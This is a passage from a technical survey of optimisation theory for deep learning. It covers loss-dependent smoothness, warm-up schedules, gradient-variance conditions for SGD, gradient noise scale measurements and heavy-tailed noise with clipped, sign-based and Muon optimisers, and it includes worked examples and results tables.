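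By contrast, they prove that gradient descent, momentum, AdaGrad and AMSGrad need at least order 1/ε steps on the one-dimensional logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), under mild limits on their settings. The slope of this loss vanishes as x grows. To reduce the loss to 10⁻⁶, x must reach about 13.8. Gradient descent with step size η = 1 needs about a million steps to get there, while a method that moves x by 0.1 per step needs 138. Adam and RMSProp can keep moving x because the quantities they divide by shrink along with the gradient.

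The fast rate depends on the lower bound on the gradient, which excludes every stationary point except global minima. The two-weight network violates this bound at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. If H₀ is positive, the fast rate is guaranteed only until the loss gap falls to about H₀/H₁. After that, the step size has to shrink with the target accuracy.

### Does curvature follow the loss in real runs?

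Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and a six-block NanoGPT model on the characters of Shakespeare's plays for 600 steps. Both runs used SGD with momentum and a step size of 0.0001. They estimated the curvature along each step by dividing the change in the gradient by the distance moved at six points and keeping the largest ratio. On logarithmic axes, the estimate roughly followed a power of the loss, with very large values at the start.

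Alimisis and colleagues trained language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the FineWeb text collection, using NanoGPT code and SGD with a constant step size of 0.0001. When estimated curvature was plotted against loss, the points fell close to a straight line for much of early training, but not at the very beginning. The points for two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-Tiny, were more scattered.

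These language-model estimates contain batch noise, as do the layer-wise fits of Riabinin and colleagues, but noise is less likely to explain the trend here. With plain SGD at this step size, noise alone would give a constant ratio of about 14,000, whereas the measured ratio fell as the loss fell. Noise could still have raised the values, and a changing correlation between successive gradients could have contributed to the slope.

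A more serious limitation is that the bound deteriorates after the early phase of training, as Alimisis and colleagues report. This fits the edge-of-stability experiments, in which curvature often rises while the loss continues to fall. To cover such a run, H₀ has to be at least as large as the curvature near the end, and the dependence on the loss then explains much less.

### Why falling curvature favours warm-up

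Practitioners usually start training with a small step size and raise it over the first part of the run, which they call warm-up. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness does not explain this well, because the gradient norm sometimes grows early in training, and the condition would then call for shorter steps. The loss usually falls, so a function-value condition calls for longer ones. Alimisis and colleagues use

ηₜ = 1/(10H₀ + 20H₁(f(xₜ) − f⋆)).

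With H₀ = 1, H₁ = 10 and an initial gap of 10, the step size starts at about 0.0005 and rises to 0.1 as the gap closes.

Their main theorem assumes exact gradients, the function-value condition everywhere, and an aiming condition. The aiming condition requires the inner product of the gradient with x − x⋆, where x⋆ is the nearest global minimiser, to be at least θ times the loss gap. For a start at distance R from the minimisers and a step size of θηₜ, gradient descent reaches a loss gap of ε within

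20H₀R²/(θ²ε) + 40H₁R²/θ²

steps. Convex losses have θ = 1. For convex losses with ρ = 1, the bound that Liu and colleagues prove for a constant step size is of order (K₀ + K₁Δ)R²/ε, where Δ is the initial gap. With K₀ = 1, K₁ = 10, Δ = 10, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, it gives about a million steps, while warm-up gives about 11,000, if we ignore constants in both.

For example, warm-up has an advantage over a constant step size in a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. A run that starts high on a wall needs short steps at first. With a constant step size, the steps stay short along the whole floor, whereas warm-up lengthens them once the run has come down.

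Without convexity or a similar property, the benefit of warm-up is less certain. In the nonconvex theorem of Liu and colleagues, warm-up replaces the initial loss gap, raised to the power ρ, with the average of that quantity over the run, so it helps little if the loss stays high for most of the run. They also prove that for any step sizes that never increase, there is a function with ρ = 1 on which gradient descent needs order K₁Δ²/ε² steps to find an ε-stationary point. Their results extend to SGD if the noise is bounded by a constant, or by a quantity that grows with the loss gap and the gradient. None of these warm-up theorems covers Adam.

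In experiments, schedules based on the theory performed about as well as ordinary warm-up. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD and compared test accuracy over six runs:

| Schedule | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the loss | 85.89% | 0.23 points |
| Linear warm-up | 85.77% | 0.23 points |
| No warm-up | 85.62% | 0.19 points |

The difference between the two kinds of warm-up is smaller than the variation between runs. Alimisis and colleagues saw a clearer benefit from warm-up when they trained language models and ViT-Tiny with Adam or AdamW. Their schedule divided the step size by the ratio of the batch loss to a tuned constant C whenever the loss was above C. It matched linear warm-up, and both beat training without warm-up. The loss can therefore control warm-up, but these results are weak evidence for the condition itself, because linear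 warm-up ignores the loss and works equally well.

### A bound built up layer by layer

The polynomial bound of Mu and Klabjan contains the weight norms themselves, so it needs neither balance nor a penalty. Their convergence theorem covers feedforward networks with k ≥ 2 layers and a single output, for any width, data set and starting point. It makes these assumptions:

- Each activation function grows at most linearly, and both the function and its slope are Lipschitz. This excludes ReLU.
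- The loss on each example is never negative, and its derivative with respect to the network's output is Lipschitz.

The derivation works through the network one layer at a time. A layer's output can change because its own weights change or because its input changes. The first effect is at most the change in the weights times the size of the input, and the second is at most the size of the weights times the change in the input. Applying this rule repeatedly bounds the change in the output, and a similar calculation from the last layer back to the first bounds the change in its gradient. Combining them gives

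‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ A(1 + √f(x)) · P(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

P is the sum of all products ‖x‖ⁱ‖y‖ʲ with i + j ≤ 2k − 2. The constant A depends on the depth, the largest layer width, the size of the inputs, and the constants of the activations and the loss. Mu and Klabjan call this condition double polynomial smoothness, because the bound is a polynomial in the weight norms at both points. The condition holds for the two-weight network even along uv = 1, because the weight norm grows with the curvature there.

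A proof of descent cannot use the norm at the next point, which depends on the step size still to be chosen. Mu and Klabjan remove it by integrating the bound along the step. The resulting descent lemma contains powers of the step length from 2 to 2k, where the classical lemma has only the square. They control all of these terms with the step size

ηₜ = 1/(B(1 + √f(xₜ))(1 + ‖xₜ‖ + ‖xₜ‖² + … + ‖xₜ‖^(2k−2))).

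If the constants for the inputs, activations and loss are all 1, then B = 2^(2k+3)dk⁵, where d is the largest layer width, counting the input dimension. Apart from these constants, the rule needs only the current loss and weight norm. Each step then lowers the loss by at least ηₜ‖∇f(xₜ)‖²/(2k).

### How the weights' growth sets the rate

The total decrease cannot exceed the starting loss, so

Σₜ ηₜ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2k f(x₀).

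The smallest squared gradient norm is therefore at most 2k f(x₀) divided by the sum of the step sizes. The step sizes shrink if the weights grow, so the proof must show that their sum still goes to infinity.

Call this sum S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance travelled is at most √(2k f(x₀)S), so the weight norm grows no faster than √S. The step size then shrinks no faster than 1/S^(k−1). Each step adds ηₜ to S, so S grows at least in proportion to T^(1/k) after T steps. Mu and Klabjan reach the same exponent by induction, with ‖x_T‖^(2k−2) growing at most like T^((k−1)/k). Their result is

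minₜ ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² is at most of order T^(−1/k).

| Depth k | Highest power of the weight norm | Rate | Steps needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | T^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 4 | 6 | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| 8 | 14 | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

Under ordinary L-smoothness, halving the bound takes twice as many steps at any depth. Mu and Klabjan recover this 1/T rate if the weights stay within a known radius, so the slower rate comes from allowing the weights to grow. They do not prove a matching lower bound, and whether depth must slow gradient descent in this way is an open question.

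The constants are a more immediate problem. In the two-weight network, B is 4,096. At (1, 0) the rule gives a step size of about 0.00005, although any constant step size up to 0.38 is safe from that starting point. For depth 4, width 512 and unit constants, B is about 1.07 × 10⁹. On CIFAR-10 the input has 3,072 numbers, which raises B to 6.4 × 10⁹. If the weight norm is 10, the sum of powers adds another factor of 1.1 million. The step size is then below 10⁻¹⁵, so most updates would round to zero in single-precision arithmetic.

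### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Mu and Klabjan therefore tested the form of the rule without its constants. They replaced 1/B with α‖x₀‖^(2k−2) and tuned α to 0.75. For depth 4 and an initial weight norm of 10, this makes the step size about 5 × 10¹⁵ times larger than the theorem allows. They also used batches of 512 images, while the theorem assumes full gradients.

With this rule, feedforward networks with GELU activations trained faster and more stably than with constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 or 0.1. The adaptive step size started high and decayed as the weights grew. The factor 1 + √f lengthens the steps as the loss falls, but the growth of the weights had a larger effect here. For a large initial weight norm, the step size is close to 0.375 at a loss of 1, well above the constants. Since the comparison did not include an ordinary decaying schedule, the gain may come from starting high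 and decaying rather than from the formula. Warm-up does the opposite, starting with small steps and increasing them.

To isolate the effect of depth, they also trained networks whose layers share one set of weights, so the number of parameters stayed fixed. Deeper networks converged more slowly, consistent with the rate, except at depth 2, where the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off above the others. When they extended the depth-2 run to 1,000 epochs, the weight norm kept growing after the loss had levelled off, which supports their decision not to assume bounded weights.

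### A wider class of networks on a bounded region

Wang derived a polynomial smoothness condition in June 2026, two months before Mu and Klabjan. The condition holds for a network's building blocks and still holds when they are added, multiplied or composed. It therefore covers attention, convolutions, residual connections and normalisation layers with a positive constant in the divisor, which together include a common type of transformer. Wang's theorem confines gradient descent to a ball around a stationary point x⋆ and uses the largest curvature bound in that ball, without working out the degree of the polynomial.

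Inside the ball, wherever the gradient norm exceeds a tolerance ε, the theorem requires

∇f(x)·(x − x⋆) ≥ −r‖∇f(x)‖²

for some constant r. This limits how strongly a gradient step can push the parameters away from x⋆. Every continuously differentiable loss satisfies the inequality with r equal to the ball's radius divided by ε, so it is a mild assumption, but that default value can make the ball enormous. With a starting loss of 1, ε = 0.01 and a step size of at most half the classical limit 2/L, the radius comes to at least 400. A polynomial of degree 6 is then of order 400⁶, or 4 × 10¹⁵.

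For squared error and almost every starting point, the theorem shows that gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient norm is at most ε. It requires one layer to be wider than the number of training examples times the data dimension. That is about 154 million units for CIFAR-10 images, which is far less than typical NTK results need but still unrealistic, as Mu and Klabjan point out. This width ensures that the squared gradient norm is at least a positive multiple of the loss at every iterate, so gradient descent cannot stall at a poor stationary point. That multiple may shrink during training, so Wang's theorem gives no fixed rate.

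## Does the variance of stochastic gradients stay bounded as the parameters move?

No single σ² bounds the variance over the whole parameter space, even in linear regression with one weight. Theorists have therefore proposed bounds that grow with the gradient, the loss or the distance from the starting point, but small neural networks can violate these too. In measurements of real training runs from 2025 and 2026, gradient noise tends to grow relative to the full gradient as the loss falls.

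### One weight and two examples

Take a model that predicts wz from an input z, and train its one weight w with half the squared error. There are two equally likely examples, with inputs 1 and 3 and both targets 0. Their gradients are w and 9w, so the full gradient is 5w and the variance is

½(w − 5w)² + ½(9w − 5w)² = 16w².

The variance is 16w², so it grows from 16 at w = 1 to 1,600 at w = 10. No constant σ² bounds it for every w, even though the loss is L-smooth with L = 5. The variance is always 0.64 times the squared full gradient, 25w².

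Patel and colleagues analyze a similar regression with random inputs and noisy targets. The stochastic gradient's variance equals the squared full gradient plus 1, where the 1 comes from noise in the targets that no weight can fit.

### Conditions that let the noise grow

Affine variance, which Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal popularised, allows both kinds of noise:

E‖g(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ₀² + σ₁²‖∇f(x)‖².

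The two-example regression satisfies this condition with σ₀² = 0 and σ₁² = 0.64, and the regression of Patel and colleagues satisfies it with both constants equal to 1. Setting σ₁ = 0 gives bounded variance. Faw and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Power of Adaptivity in SGD* that bounded variance amounts to assuming almost noiseless gradients wherever the full gradient is large.

Strong growth is a stricter condition with no constant term:

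E‖g(x)‖² ≤ α‖∇f(x)‖².

This condition holds in the two-example regression with α = 1.64. It requires every example's gradient to be zero wherever the full gradient is zero, so the model must fit every example when the loss is at its minimum. If the second target were 3 instead of 0, the minimum would be at w = 0.9, where the two gradients are 0.9 and −0.9, and no α would satisfy the condition. Affine variance would still hold, for instance with σ₀² = 1.62 and σ₁² = 1.28. Language models cannot fit every example either, because the same words continue differently in different texts.

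At a stationary point, affine variance allows noise of at most σ₀², however high the loss is there. This is too strict for a poor stationary point at which the examples pull strongly in opposite directions. Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, show that it can fail for an average of just two functions. Their replacement, expected smoothness or the ABC condition, adds a term for the loss gap:

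E‖g(x)‖² ≤ 2A(f(x) − f⋆) + B‖∇f(x)‖² + C.

They prove that the condition holds automatically if the loss on each example is L-smooth and bounded below. Each example's squared gradient is then at most 2L times the gap between its loss and its lower bound, and averaging over the examples gives the condition with B = 0. In the two-example regression, the larger smoothness constant is 9 and the average loss is 2.5w², so the bound on the mean squared gradient is 45w², close to the true value of 41w². The proof doesn't apply to networks with two or more trainable layers, because their losses on individual examples are not L-smooth.

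| Condition | Noise it allows at a stationary point |
|---|---|
| Strong growth | none |
| Bounded variance | at most σ² |
| Affine variance | at most σ₀² |
| ABC | at most C plus 2A times the loss gap |

### What changes in the SGD proof

Under affine variance, the bound on the squared length of a stochastic gradient becomes

E‖gₜ‖² ≤ (1 + σ₁²)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + σ₀².

The descent lemma multiplies this by Lη²/2. If η ≤ 1/(L(1 + σ₁²)), the part proportional to the squared gradient uses up at most half of the guaranteed decrease, and the rest of the proof is unchanged:

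(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ₀².

Proportional noise only requires a smaller step size. In the two-example regression, the largest step size the proof allows falls from 0.2 to 0.122. With this step size, SGD multiplies the expected value of w² by 0.39 at every step and converges to the exact minimum, because the noise disappears there. A nonzero constant σ₀² still creates a noise floor and leads to the usual 1/ε⁴ rate. Under strong growth there is no floor, and SGD needs only order 1/ε² steps, like gradient descent.

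The loss term in the ABC condition is harder to absorb, since a high loss does not imply a large gradient. It can multiply the loss gap by up to 1 + LAη² at every step. Khaled and Richtárik prove, for η ≤ 1/(LB) and T steps,

minₜ E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2(1 + LAη²)ᵀΔ/(ηT) + LηC.

For L = A = 100 and T = 10,000, a step size of 0.001 makes the growth factor about 10⁴³, while 0.0001 keeps it below 2.72. A step size of at most 1/√(LAT) always keeps the factor bounded, and the 1/ε⁴ rate still holds.

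### Why adaptive step sizes are harder

Faw and colleagues studied AdaGrad-Norm, the scalar form of AdaGrad. Its divisor bₜ, with bₜ² = bₜ₋₁² + ‖gₜ‖², includes the current gradient.

Suppose that in one dimension the full gradient is G > 0, and the stochastic gradient is −G with probability 0.9 and 19G with probability 0.1. The stochastic gradient has mean G and variance 36G², so it satisfies affine variance with σ₀ = 0 and σ₁ = 6. If bₜ₋₁ is close to zero, every step has length about η regardless of the gradient's size. On average, nine steps in ten then go uphill, each about as long as the one that goes downhill. If bₜ₋₁ is 100G, the current gradient hardly affects the divisor, and the expected step is within 4% of the unbiased step.

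For SGD, a smaller η handles proportional noise. Here the bias grows with the gradient and can cancel the whole expected decrease, whatever η is. Faw and colleagues call a step good if at least half of the expected decrease remains after the bias. They show that most steps are typically good, and they offset the damage from each bad step with progress from good steps close to it in time.

They also need to bound the divisor without assuming bounded gradients. AdaGrad-Norm never moves farther than η in one step, so under L-smoothness the gradient norm grows by at most ηL per step. This gives a crude bound on the sum of squared gradients, which they tighten repeatedly. The final rate is 1/√T up to powers of ln T. It holds with high probability, and the user does not need to know L, σ₀ or σ₁. *Stability and convergence analysis of AdaGrad for non-convex optimization* (Jin, Wang and Wang, 2024)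 later proved a rate of order (ln T)/√T for the expected average. For Adam, *High Probability Convergence of Adam Under Unbounded Gradients and Affine Variance Noise* (Hong and Lin, 2023) assumes an affine limit on each coordinate, while the 2026 theorem of Jin, Cheng and colleagues covers a form of the ABC condition.

### Losses that violate the ABC condition

Patel and colleagues' two small classifiers have unbounded variance but satisfy the ABC condition because of their weight penalty. One of the two training examples has only zeros as input, so its gradient is just the penalty's gradient, x. The variance is therefore ‖∇f(x) − x‖², which is at most 2‖∇f(x)‖² + 2‖x‖², and the penalty ensures ‖x‖² ≤ 2f(x).

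Without a penalty, conflicting labels are enough to break the condition. For example, the two-weight network with output uv could be trained on two equally likely examples with input 1 and targets 1 and −1. At (u, v) = (0, t), the loss is ½, its minimum, and the full gradient is zero. But the derivative with respect to u is −t on one example and t on the other, so the variance is t², which no fixed A, B and C can bound for every t.

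Poisson regression violates the condition even though its loss is convex. It models the average of a count y as e^(θz), where z is the input, and its loss is e^(θz) − yθz. Patel and colleagues draw y and z independently from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Large inputs are rare, but when θ is positive the gradient grows exponentially with z, and the variance depends on the squared gradient, which has twice the exponent.

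| θ | Loss | Full gradient | Mean squared stochastic gradient, relative to the squared full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 14 | about 180 |
| 2 | 593 | about 4,400 | about 3 × 10¹⁹ |

This example requires unbounded inputs, because on a finite training set the largest input eventually dominates both quantities as θ grows, and their ratio levels off. The two-weight network needs only two training examples, so it is more worrying for deep learning.

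### Convergence or divergence, but no rate

The theorem of Patel and colleagues, by which SGD either converges to a stationary point or goes to infinity, also covers Poisson regression. In full, it assumes the following for some α with 0 < α ≤ 1:

- The loss has a lower bound.
- On every bounded set, the gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance moved to the power α.
- Stochastic gradients are unbiased, and E‖g‖^(1+α) has an upper limit on every bounded set.
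- The step sizes have an infinite sum, but the sum of ηₜ^(1+α) is finite.

Values of α below 1 allow noise with infinite variance. Even then, the theorem rules out endless cycling.

The main difficulty is that the curvature along a step depends on the same random batch as the step. Patel and colleagues follow a run only while it stays within a ball of radius R, where one smoothness constant applies. A step from inside this ball to outside the ball of radius R + 1 must have length at least 1, and the moment bound and the shrinking step sizes limit how much such steps can contribute.

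The constants may grow arbitrarily fast with R, so the theorem gives no rate. For any proposed rate, one can construct a loss, noise and a starting point that violate it.

Under a further technical assumption, the loss converges to a finite value even if the parameters diverge. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot interpret this assumption simply. In their linear regression, the loss goes to infinity if the weight does, so the weight cannot diverge and SGD finds the minimum.

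### Noise that grows with distance

The Blum–Gladyshev condition, from the 1950s and 1960s, lies between the ABC condition and this very general theorem. It allows E‖g(x)‖² to grow like the squared distance from a fixed point. *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (Alacaoglu, Malitsky and Wright, 2025) shows that the ABC condition implies the Blum–Gladyshev condition for L-smooth losses with a minimiser. Under this condition, a method that pulls every step slightly back towards the starting point still achieves the optimal 1/√T rate for convex losses.

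Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, replace the square with an adjustable power a between 0 and 2 and apply the limit to the variance:

E‖g(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ B²‖x − x₀‖ᵃ + G².

For L-smooth nonconvex losses, they prove that the number of stochastic gradients needed grows like 1/ε^(4+a), and that no method can improve on this exponent. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many gradients when a = 2, compared with the usual 16 times when a = 0. Their SGD achieves the 1/ε^(4+a) rate by using larger batches as the parameters move away from x₀.

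They estimated *a* for three OLMo2 language models by moving the randomly initialised weights various distances in random directions and measuring the gradient variance over batches of four sequences.

| Model | Fitted a | Distance at which the fitted variance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100M parameters | 0.98 | about 230 |
| 600M parameters | 1.38 | about 430 |
| 1B parameters | 1.49 | about 530 |

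The variance clearly depends on the weights. But Fazla and colleagues took these measurements without any training, and an optimiser moves towards low loss rather than in a random direction. Worst-case growth can also be faster. In a chain of four weights with the same conflicting labels, the variance at (0, t, t, t) is t⁶, which violates the condition for every a up to 2.

In pretraining, the 1B model reached a validation loss of 2.633 with their growing batches, compared with 2.685 with a small fixed batch and 2.670 with a large fixed one. The growing-batch run took about 5% as many steps as the small-batch run. These results support increasing the batch size during training, but they are weak evidence for the distance formula because the comparison included no other growing schedule.

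### The noise-to-gradient ratio during training

Most measurements from real training runs are of the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its simplified form is the variance of a single-example gradient divided by the squared norm of the full gradient, which is 0.64 in the two-example regression. Averaging the gradient over a batch of B independent examples divides the variance by B, so when the batch size equals the noise scale, the variance equals the squared norm of the full gradient.

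Comparing two batch sizes avoids computing the full gradient. In the regression at w = 1, the mean squared gradient is 41 for single examples and 29 for batches of four. Only a full gradient of 5 and a variance of 16 fit both values. When many processors train a model together, each one computes a small-batch gradient anyway, and averaging these gives the large-batch gradient.

*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the noise scale in 433 training runs with AdamW. It increased during training, reaching about a million tokens in GPT-style language models, tens of thousands of images in ResNet classifiers and hundreds of images in diffusion models. Language models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss.

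At a noise scale of one million tokens, the variance is 7.6 times the squared norm of the full gradient for a batch of 131,072 tokens and 0.48 times for a batch of 2.1 million. If all of this noise were proportional to the gradient, the affine theorem would limit the step size to 1/(8.6L) for the smaller batch and 1/(1.5L) for the larger one.

The noise scale would stay constant if the variance were proportional to the squared gradient norm, so its rise suggests that the variance doesn't follow that pattern alone. Under bounded variance, the noise scale can rise as the gradient shrinks, and halving the gradient norm can quadruple it. The variance itself may also grow. Aach and colleagues released both components of the noise scale, which would allow a direct fit of σ₀² and σ₁², but their analysis focuses on the ratio.

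The measured noise also depends on the optimiser's settings, as curvature does. For one GPT model and batch size, varying the step size by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale by a factor of nearly 10. Runs with well-tuned step sizes followed similar curves even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

Practitioners have used the noise scale to estimate the critical batch size, above which larger batches waste data. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested this estimate on OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They continued training from saved checkpoints for 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes and looked for the largest one that did not raise the loss. This critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude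 lower than this, and for the larger model it followed a different trend.

Aach and colleagues likewise found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size for language and diffusion models, though by much less, and overestimated it for image classifiers. The two groups define the critical batch size differently. Its link to the noise scale also assumes SGD and equal curvature in every direction, whereas these models train with Adam-type methods and have very uneven curvature. The ratio can still be a valid measure of noise even if it predicts the critical batch size poorly.

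Developers of large models already increase the batch size during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), the batch size grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens for LLaMA 3, and from 16 million to 128 million for MiniMax-01. As the critical batch size grew, Merrill and colleagues doubled their batch size two times, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer steps.

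## Are stochastic gradients heavy-tailed, and does that explain why Adam beats SGD?

Most of the noise conditions so far let the variance grow but assume it is finite at each setting of the parameters. Some researchers think infinite variance is the better assumption for language models, because a few batches produce gradients far larger than the rest. They also argue that Adam beats SGD because it handles such batches better. There is some evidence for heavy tails, but it is hard to interpret. The case that they explain Adam's advantage is weaker, because on transformers the advantage remains when every step uses the whole dataset, which removes the noise.

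### Noise with a mean but no variance

The usual heavy-tailed assumption replaces the variance with a lower moment. For some p between 1 and 2, it requires

E‖g(x) − ∇f(x)‖ᵖ ≤ σᵖ for every x.

With p = 2, this is bounded variance. A smaller p also allows rare values so large that the variance is infinite.

For example, suppose the noise has size 4ᵏ with probability 7/8ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a random sign.

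| Size | Probability | Contribution to the mean size | Contribution to the mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 16 | 0.109 | 1.75 | 28 |
| 64 | 0.0137 | 0.875 | 56 |
| 4,096 | 0.000027 | 0.109 | 448 |

Each size is four times the one before and one-eighth as likely. The contributions to the mean size halve from one size to the next and add up to 7, while the contributions to the mean square double, so the mean square is infinite. The p-th moment is finite for every p below 1.5, which is the distribution's tail index.

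Any sample from this distribution has a finite variance, but that variance does not converge as the sample grows. A sample a thousand times larger typically has a variance about ten times larger, because it contains more extreme values.

### From image classifiers to BERT

In 2019, Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban estimated the tail index of gradient noise in image classifiers and concluded that the noise was far from normally distributed. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) connected heavy-tailed noise to the choice of optimiser. It compared ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where SGD with momentum beats Adam, with BERT on Wikipedia and books, where Adam beats SGD by a wide margin.

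One experiment kept ResNet-50 and BERT at their random initialisations and measured the length of the gradient noise vector for every batch in the dataset. For ResNet-50, the lengths clustered around their mean, and the estimated variance settled as the sample grew. For BERT, some lengths were far above the mean, and the estimated variance had not settled as the sample approached ten million. During training, BERT's noise became more concentrated, while ResNet-50's barely changed.

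Both the architecture and the data contributed to the heavy tails. A model with attention layers had heavy-tailed gradient noise on Wikipedia text and on artificial, normally distributed inputs. Without the attention layers, the noise was heavy-tailed only on Wikipedia text.

### Rates for clipped, normalised and plain SGD

Clipping limits the effect of a huge gradient but biases the average. Zhang and colleagues bound both the bias and the remaining noise. If the full gradient is at most half the threshold τ, the clipped gradient has a bias of at most 2σᵖ/τᵖ⁻¹, and the noise adds at most 4σᵖτ²⁻ᵖ to its mean square. For p = 1.5 and σ = 1, these limits are 2/√τ and 4√τ. Reducing the bias limit to ε requires a threshold of 4/ε², which raises the noise limit to 8/ε. SGD with bounded variance needs a number of steps proportional to the variance divided by ε⁴. Replacing the variance with 8/ε shows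 that clipped SGD needs order 1/ε⁵ steps.

For general p, clipped SGD on an L-smooth nonconvex loss provably reaches a gradient norm of order T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)) after T steps, and provably no method can improve on this exponent when σ is large enough.

They give an example in which plain SGD starts at the minimum of x²/2 and the noise has infinite variance. After one step, the expected squared gradient is infinite, whatever the fixed step size. But this expectation is a poor guide to a typical run. With the noise in the table and a step size of 0.1, seven runs in eight are only 0.4 away from the minimum after that step, and extremely rare runs make the average infinite.

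Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2026), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, therefore measure progress with the p-th power instead of the square where necessary. They show that SGD with step sizes fixed in advance achieves the best possible rate on convex losses over a bounded domain and on strongly convex losses. Both results assume that the whole stochastic gradient, not just the noise, has a bounded p-th moment. On L-smooth nonconvex losses, where it is enough to bound the p-th moment of the noise, SGD still converges, but more slowly than with clipping.

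| p | Steps to gradient norm ε, clipped SGD | Steps to gradient norm ε, plain SGD | Extra work to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times for both |
| 1.5 | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁶ | 32 times and 64 times |
| 1.2 | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε¹² | 256 times and 4,096 times |

The slower rate is unavoidable for plain SGD with any predetermined step sizes that never increase. At p = 1.5, reducing the chance of failure from 10% to 1% also multiplies SGD's lower bound by 100, whereas the bounds for normalised methods depend on that chance only through a power of a logarithm.

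Normalised SGD, which gives every step the same length, can converge under heavy-tailed noise without clipping. *Gradient Normalization Provably Benefits Nonconvex SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Sun, Liu and Yuan, 2024) proves this for losses whose gradient is L-Lipschitz on every training example. This assumption is strong. As the proof shows, if no example's gradient is longer than B at the start, then after T steps of length γ none is longer than B + LγT. The noise is therefore bounded throughout the run, so its variance is finite after all. Liu and Zhou (2025) proved that normalised SGD with momentum achieves the optimal rate, also without clipping.

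None of this theory shows an advantage specific to Adam. The theorem of Tyurin and colleagues gives Adam the same exponent as clipped SGD. Chezhegov and colleagues showed in 2025 that Adam and AdaGrad can have poor high-probability convergence when the noise is heavy-tailed, and that clipping fixes this.

### Muon and sign methods

SignSGD uses only the sign of each entry of the averaged gradient, so, like Muon, it limits the effect of a huge gradient without a clipping threshold.

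Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, prove the optimal T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)) rate for both methods and the related methods Lion and Muonlight. For SignSGD and Lion, they bound the p-th moment of the noise in each coordinate and let the bound grow with that coordinate's gradient.

Averaging gradients is essential because the sign of a single noisy gradient can be wrong most of the time. In the simulation by Reddi and colleagues, which has rare gradients of 1010, the sign is wrong 99% of the time. The theorems therefore use averages over more steps for longer runs. For p = 1.5 and a million steps, ignoring constants, the average covers about 4,000 steps, compared with about 20 at the common momentum setting of 0.95.

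For Muon, the natural measure of the gradient is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, prove that for an m × n matrix, Muon brings this norm below ε after order

min{m, n} · (ΔL/ε²) · (σ/ε)^(p/(p−1))

stochastic gradients. Converting the known guarantees for Euclidean methods to the same norm replaces min{m, n} with its power (3p − 2)/(2(p − 1)). If the smaller side is 10,000 and p = 1.5, the factor is 10⁴ for Muon and 10¹⁰ for the Euclidean methods.

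At p = 2 the factors are 10⁴ and 10⁸, so most of Muon's advantage in this comparison does not come from heavy tails. The comparison also uses the same L and σ for both methods, although the Euclidean constants can be smaller.

Hübler and colleagues also prove that the factor min{m, n} is unavoidable. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) extends this lower bound to every randomised method that uses only stochastic gradients, and to sufficiently large square matrices. Muon therefore has the best possible rate in the nuclear norm under these assumptions. These results do not establish whether the noise in real networks has a tail index below 2.

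### Measurements from 2026

Zhang and Lin estimated tail indices for nanochat, a language model with 287 million parameters, on the ClimbMix text collection. At each of eight checkpoints, they computed gradients on 32 batches of 256 sequences and subtracted the average gradient. For each weight matrix, they pooled all entries of the remaining noise and applied the estimator that Simsekli and colleagues had used. The attention matrices had indices near 2. In the feedforward layers, the indices were slightly lower for the matrices that expand the hidden representation and between about 1.18 and 1.27 for the matrices that shrink it again. For a small image classifier on CIFAR, the estimates were between 1.12 and 1.25.

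Yu and colleagues trained nanoGPT on the C4 text collection and plotted the gradient noise in randomly chosen coordinates at initialisation. Extreme values were more common than a normal distribution would produce. At later checkpoints, the size of the noise grew roughly in proportion to the gradient, as their condition allows.

Hübler and colleagues inferred p indirectly. They trained Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, on 1.4 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using a family of optimisers indexed by a number r. This number determines how the optimiser measures the size of a matrix from its singular values, with r = 2 for Euclidean normalisation and r = ∞ for Muon. Their theory predicts that performance improves until r reaches about p/(p − 1) and may then level off or get worse, so perplexity, a measure of prediction error, should stop falling near that point.

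| r | Final perplexity | p at which the theory expects gains to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.18 | 2 |
| 3 | 34.51 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 33.54 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 33.02 | 1.14 |
| ∞ | 33.34 | 1 |

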